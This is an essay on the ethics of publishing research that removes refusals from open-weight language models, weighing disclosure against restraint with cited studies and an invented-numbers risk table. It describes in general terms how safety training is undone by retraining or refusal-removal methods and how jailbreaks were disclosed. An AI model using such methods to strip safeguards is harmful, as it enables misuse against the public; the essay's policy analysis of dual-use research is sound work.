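Publishing an attack stops people from trusting a safeguard that doesn't work. A developer that expects its model to keep refusing after release may publish weights it would otherwise have kept private, and a regulator may accept a high refusal rate as proof of safety. Arditi and colleagues published their 2024 paper on refusal for a similar reason. They thought researchers and policymakers needed to agree on how limited current safety training was.

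Secrecy may also achieve very little, because attackers can look for the same weaknesses. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes withholding such findings as "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to learn how a system works. One precedent is GPT-2, an early language model whose largest version OpenAI held back in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

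Science also depends on replication. Researchers repeated and extended the 2024 experiments by Arditi and colleagues and found that the original account of refusal was too simple. Chhabra and Khalili drew on the same work to repair models that compression had made less safe. Both the correction and the repair would have been much harder if Arditi and colleagues had announced only that refusals were easy to remove.

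### The case for restraint

Most people who want an AI system's help with a crime couldn't invent a way to remove its refusals, but many more could follow detailed instructions. If the model has open weights, the developer can't use those instructions to fix the copies people already have.

Researchers can often warn developers about an attack without publishing instructions for it. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported that retraining could undo a large model's safety training. Its researchers worried that someone might misuse their altered model or copy their work, so they withheld the model, the training data and the exact method. Developers still learned not to rely on refusals in a model with public weights. Attackers could learn the general technique from the paper's title, but they had to work out the rest.

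Avoiding security through obscurity is good advice for designing safeguards, because a safeguard that fails as soon as people understand it is a poor one. But that doesn't mean explaining an attack is harmless. The researchers who used the phrase in 2026 also told developers about their results before publishing and left out dangerous details, so they evidently thought some secrecy was worthwhile.

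### When does disclosure help attackers more?

Shevlane and Dafoe compare what a publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The same is true of defenders, but they also need a solution to exist and to be practical to deploy everywhere.

By this standard, publishing a software flaw is usually a good idea once the vendor has had time to patch it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, which let one key open every door in a building. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

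Open-weight models are harder to protect than buildings with bad locks, because a building's owner wants to replace a bad lock, while someone who has removed a model's refusals doesn't want them back. Publishing a removal method therefore helps defenders mainly by improving later models and informing decisions about whether to release them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more to promote misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of AI research. Their main reason was that misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Removing refusals doesn't exploit such a habit, so their overall conclusion is less useful here than the individual questions they ask. They also left out the benefits of science beyond security, and said their analysis should be only one part of a decision about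 publishing.

Their most useful idea is a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and a finished model helps people who couldn't afford to train one. The difference between releasing an insight and releasing code has narrowed since 2020, because an AI coding assistant can often turn a clear description into a working program.

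### Is it enough that people already know?

Arditi and colleagues judged that publishing their method for removing refusals didn't substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights. People already knew that retraining could remove an open-weight model's refusals, and the researchers thought their simpler method made this only marginally easier. They acknowledged that the risk could grow as models became more capable.

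There is reasonable evidence that some criminals already had models that didn't refuse before these methods were published. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, appeared five months earlier. It identified eight underlying models, at least four of which would produce harmful content without any filtering. Two of these were open models and two were OpenAI's. OpenAI's were better at writing malicious code and phishing emails, and using them didn't depend on anyone altering public weights. But the study doesn't show that everyone who wanted a model that didn't refuse could get one.

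The argument is less convincing when researchers reuse it for better methods. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) also notes that people already know about retraining, and concludes that its more efficient method doesn't change the risk of releasing weights. But if the new method is easier than retraining, a method that easy may not have been public before. The conclusion could still be right if difficulty and expense weren't stopping anybody, which is plausible for a small model that a hobbyist can retrain cheaply.

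It is less plausible for the largest models. Running and retraining those takes so much computing power and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A method that required less of either would let more people alter these models, though they would still need the computers to run them.

Before publishing a method for removing refusals, researchers should ask whether an equally easy method is already public. It isn't enough that people know refusals can be removed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* similarly suggests deciding what to disclose by whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Arditi and colleagues say their work reduced the effort slightly.

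Shevlane and Dafoe would reject "already public" as a defence. They want researchers to disregard both the existing literature and the likelihood that somebody else will publish, and to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is right for future publications, because if every laboratory assumes that a rival will publish anyway, they will all publish. But it goes too far when applied to work that is already out. Nobody can withdraw the 2024 paper, so hiding what it already explains would sacrifice scientific benefits without making anyone safer.

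Shevlane and Dafoe are also right to worry about a series of small steps. If five papers each made removing refusals 30 per cent easier than the last, they would reduce the effort by about 83 per cent, yet a reviewer who considered them one at a time might approve them all. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the same point about model releases, and recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Conferences that receive many papers on refusal could do this too.

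### An example with invented numbers

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a way to structure the argument. They wanted to know how much harm an open-weight model adds to what people could do with closed models or older technology. Their framework asks for six things:

1. a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
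2. the risk that exists without open models
3. the defences that exist without them
4. evidence of how much risk open models add
5. how easily new defences could deal with the added risk
6. the assumptions and uncertainties in the answer

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say those six are insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but stress that this doesn't make them wrong.

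The same questions apply to a paper on removing refusals. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20,000 people can already remove the refusals of an open-weight model, and that one in 10,000 of them, or two people, wants to use it for a serious attack. If the model is very capable, each of the two has a 1 per cent chance per year of carrying out an attack that would have failed without the model. If the model is weak, the chance is 0.01 per cent.

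| What researchers release | People who can get a model that doesn't refuse | Dangerous people among them | Expected attacks in ten years, capable model | Expected attacks in ten years, weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| The finding | 25,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| A detailed method | 70,000 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| An easy program | 500,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.05 |
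| An altered model | 2,000,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |

The marginal risk of each release is the difference between its row and the top row. With the capable model, a detailed method adds half an attack in ten years and an easy-to-use program adds nearly five attacks. With the weak model, even the program adds less than a twentieth of an attack, so a modest benefit to science could justify releasing it.

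Defenders may also benefit from publication. Suppose the finding persuades the developer to leave dangerous knowledge out of its next capable model, which halves every attacker's chance of success. The expected number of attacks is 0.2 if nothing is published. Publishing only the finding reduces it to 0.125, but publishing the detailed method raises it to 0.35. The method would do as well as the finding alone only if it helped the developer cut each attacker's chance by about 82 per cent instead of 50. That is possible, but researchers who expect it should be able to explain what the developer would do with the extra detail.

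The developer's improvements to a new model help only if attackers switch to it. Attackers can keep using the old model if it is good enough for their purposes.

The example also assumes that nobody has shared an altered copy of the model. In practice, a dangerous person doesn't need to remove the refusals themselves, because a skilled team can do it once and share the result. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that one producer's 192 altered models led to 1,800 repackaged copies by other people. If an altered copy is already available, the bottom row applies whatever researchers publish, and a new method adds very little. An altered copy of the next model might appear after one day instead of ten, but someone planning a serious attack can usually wait that long.

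This is the best argument for publishing most methods, stronger than the argument that people already know about retraining. It fails when volunteers couldn't otherwise have altered the model, which might be the case if the model is very large or its developer has found a way to make the safeguards hard to remove. Publishing a method for defeating such a safeguard would carry a high marginal risk, even if many papers on removing ordinary refusals were already public.

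### More capable models

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, there was no known evidence that they had successfully used open models, and defenders could run the same searches. But the researchers found a considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, and there was little prospect of controlling software that could run on a phone.

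The answer on software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both need checking again now that Anthropic has found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can sometimes write working exploits for known browser flaws. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes and wanted the analysis repeated as models improved.

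A method for removing refusals can become more dangerous after publication, because one that unlocks little in a small model may unlock a great deal in a larger successor, if it still works. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared what open-weight models from two families will do with and without their safeguards. The gap in dangerous capabilities widened as the models grew.

A method that works across many current model families, as the 2024 method did, is more likely to work on future models than one that depends on a peculiarity of a single model, although a researcher can't be sure it will. She should therefore judge the risk of publishing a broad method by the models she expects in two or three years rather than by today's, because she can't withdraw the method once it is published.

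A developer about to release a model that could help with hacking or biology has more need to know that people can remove its refusals than one releasing a mediocre chatbot. So as models become more capable, there is more reason to publish the finding that refusals can be removed, but less reason to publish instructions for doing it.

### Better defences or more misuse?

Published attacks have probably improved defences. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous knowledge out of training data after other researchers had shown how easily people could undo safeguards added later. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what the model could do after harmful retraining, which suggests the company did not trust refusals to survive.

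The clearest example is *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), in which the UK's AI Security Institute described a new class of jailbreaks for hosted models. The institute had warned two companies at least six weeks earlier, and both reproduced the attack and began work on defences. The public lesson was that developers need to look for patterns across batches of requests rather than only judge each exchange separately, and the institute could teach this without publishing its prompts or code.

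Open-weight developers have benefited less from years of published attacks, since the safeguards they add after the main training are still easy to undo. A lack of full details about each new removal method doesn't seem to have prevented them from building stronger safeguards.

Published methods may also have increased the supply of altered models, which has grown steeply since 2024. But the sharpest rise came only after someone automated the work, about 17 months after the refusal paper. This suggests that convenient software mattered more than the scientific explanation, although the software presumably drew on published research. New and better open-weight models may also have given people more reason to alter them.

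A larger supply of altered models does not necessarily lead to more harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. It identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern, but they are also the people most likely to be able to remove safeguards without a new paper. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence that they are safe. The warning is fair, because few of the models released so far could have contributed much to a catastrophe.

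Publication has helped some defenders and made altered models easier to obtain, but nobody has good figures for the harm it has prevented or caused. Researchers could improve the evidence with little effort by recording, when they publish a method, how much time it saves a competent person compared with the best public alternative. Other people could later check whether altered models began to appear sooner.

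### Should interpretability research be secret?

Some people in AI safety would keep far more interpretability research private, for reasons that have little to do with refusals. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) were mainly concerned that publishing this research would make AI systems more capable. They found no single answer for the whole field. They suggested publishing low-risk work widely, but first showing work with a high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people. A new detector or another example of a known effect would usually be low-risk, while a fundamental insight might not be.

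They also warned that a few papers probably account for most of the good and harm. A researcher who has published five minor results without causing trouble has therefore learned very little about what will happen when she publishes a major one. Similarly, a hundred harmless papers on removing refusals from small models are weak evidence about the effects of publishing one that defeats the best protection on a large model.

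The people they consulted disagreed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large community that shared research freely and kept it from everyone else. Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote the 2024 refusal paper, strongly opposed general secrecy. He thought choosing the right research mattered more than deciding what to publish, since work that could directly cause harm if published was probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper made a similar point about work that is too risky to publish.

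Nanda and Casper's advice suits refusal removal. Researchers can usually use existing public methods to study how a model refuses, so they should need a good reason to develop a stronger one, such as testing a developer's new protection before release. A small improvement on a standard benchmark isn't a good enough reason.

Soares's closed community would suit this research poorly. Small developers and independent researchers would be the least likely to get in, although they may have the most to learn about how fragile their models' refusals are. The community would also be likely to leak the methods if it were large, and would have few people to notice mistakes if it were small.

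A ban would be worse still. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reviews the debate over "forbidden knowledge", meaning research that some people consider too dangerous to share. It cites Marchant and Pope's objections that countries couldn't enforce a ban internationally, that legislators would struggle to define the forbidden work, and that the law would soon be out of date. Nobody can reliably predict which research will prove harmful, either. These are strong objections to outlawing research on refusals, but not to a scientist choosing to leave some code out of her paper.

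Kaffee and colleagues also surveyed people who work on language technology, and the results suggest that many researchers need help with such decisions. Of the 48 people who completed it, 77 per cent thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse of their work, and only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institutions' support.

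Survey respondents rated interpretability 3.0 out of 5 for vulnerability to misuse, compared with 4.3 for practical applications of language technology. The harms they associated with interpretability were manipulation and "ethics washing", which means using ethical language to make a harmful product look respectable. The survey was small and closed in June 2022, two years before the refusal paper, so its score isn't a good guide to the current risk of refusal research.

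Barez and colleagues have since given more specific advice in their November 2026 survey of interpretability research. They urge researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold them when it is too great. Anyone who finds a failure in a deployed model should work with its developer to fix it before releasing the details. Developers should combine several independent safeguards and test them against attackers who know exactly how they work.

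Barez and colleagues nevertheless oppose restricting interpretability research itself. Openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that might otherwise be missed, and they point out that better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defence. This position is compatible with occasionally withholding a method, since the field would still publish nearly everything. But they don't explain how to recognise when publication would be too harmful. Their advice to fix the problem before publishing also works much better for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

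Anthropic decides case by case whether to publish its research. Christopher Olah, who works on interpretability there, has written that the company doesn't treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI, and has a formal review for difficult cases. This is sensible, but Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe, so other researchers can't learn much from its decisions.

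### The finding, the recipe and the altered model

A researcher should publish the finding unless she has an unusual reason not to. She can name the models she tested and report how completely their refusals failed and which defences worked. If she finds a serious weakness in an unreleased model, she should tell the developer before publishing, because the developer can change the model or keep its weights private only before release.

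An explanation of how refusals work should usually be published too, because it probably helps defenders more than attackers. The author should consider separately whether the explanation is complete enough for a stranger to get the same result without doing their own research.

Researchers can test how much a paper would help an attacker before they publish it. The AI Security Institute left important details out of its jailbreak paper, then watched experienced research engineers try to rebuild the method from the public version. It concluded that they would need substantial further research. A university could run the same test on a paper about removing refusals, if it gave the engineers the AI assistants an attacker would have. If they rebuilt the method in an afternoon and it was much easier than any public method, the paper would need to leave out more detail.

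Researchers should publish a method for removing refusals when it adds little to what people can already do, because publication helps others replicate the work. If the method is much easier to use than existing ones, or defeats a protection that existing methods can't, they should share it only with others who have a reason to check it, especially if it works on a model capable of helping with a serious attack. This restriction doesn't apply to an attack on a new protection that exists only in a laboratory, because publishing it gives criminals no useful model and may stop a developer from relying on the protection.

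Releasing a convenient program calls for more caution than publishing a paper, even if both contain the same idea. People who would never read the paper can use the program, and other scientists can usually check the central claim with rougher code that works on one small model.

Researchers have the least reason to publish the altered model itself. An evaluator who needs one can usually make it or get it privately from a colleague, while publication gives it to people who couldn't have made it. Another altered copy hardly matters if the model is weak and thousands of people have already altered it. If the model is highly capable, the researcher can keep the altered copy on a secure computer and let reviewers send it test questions.
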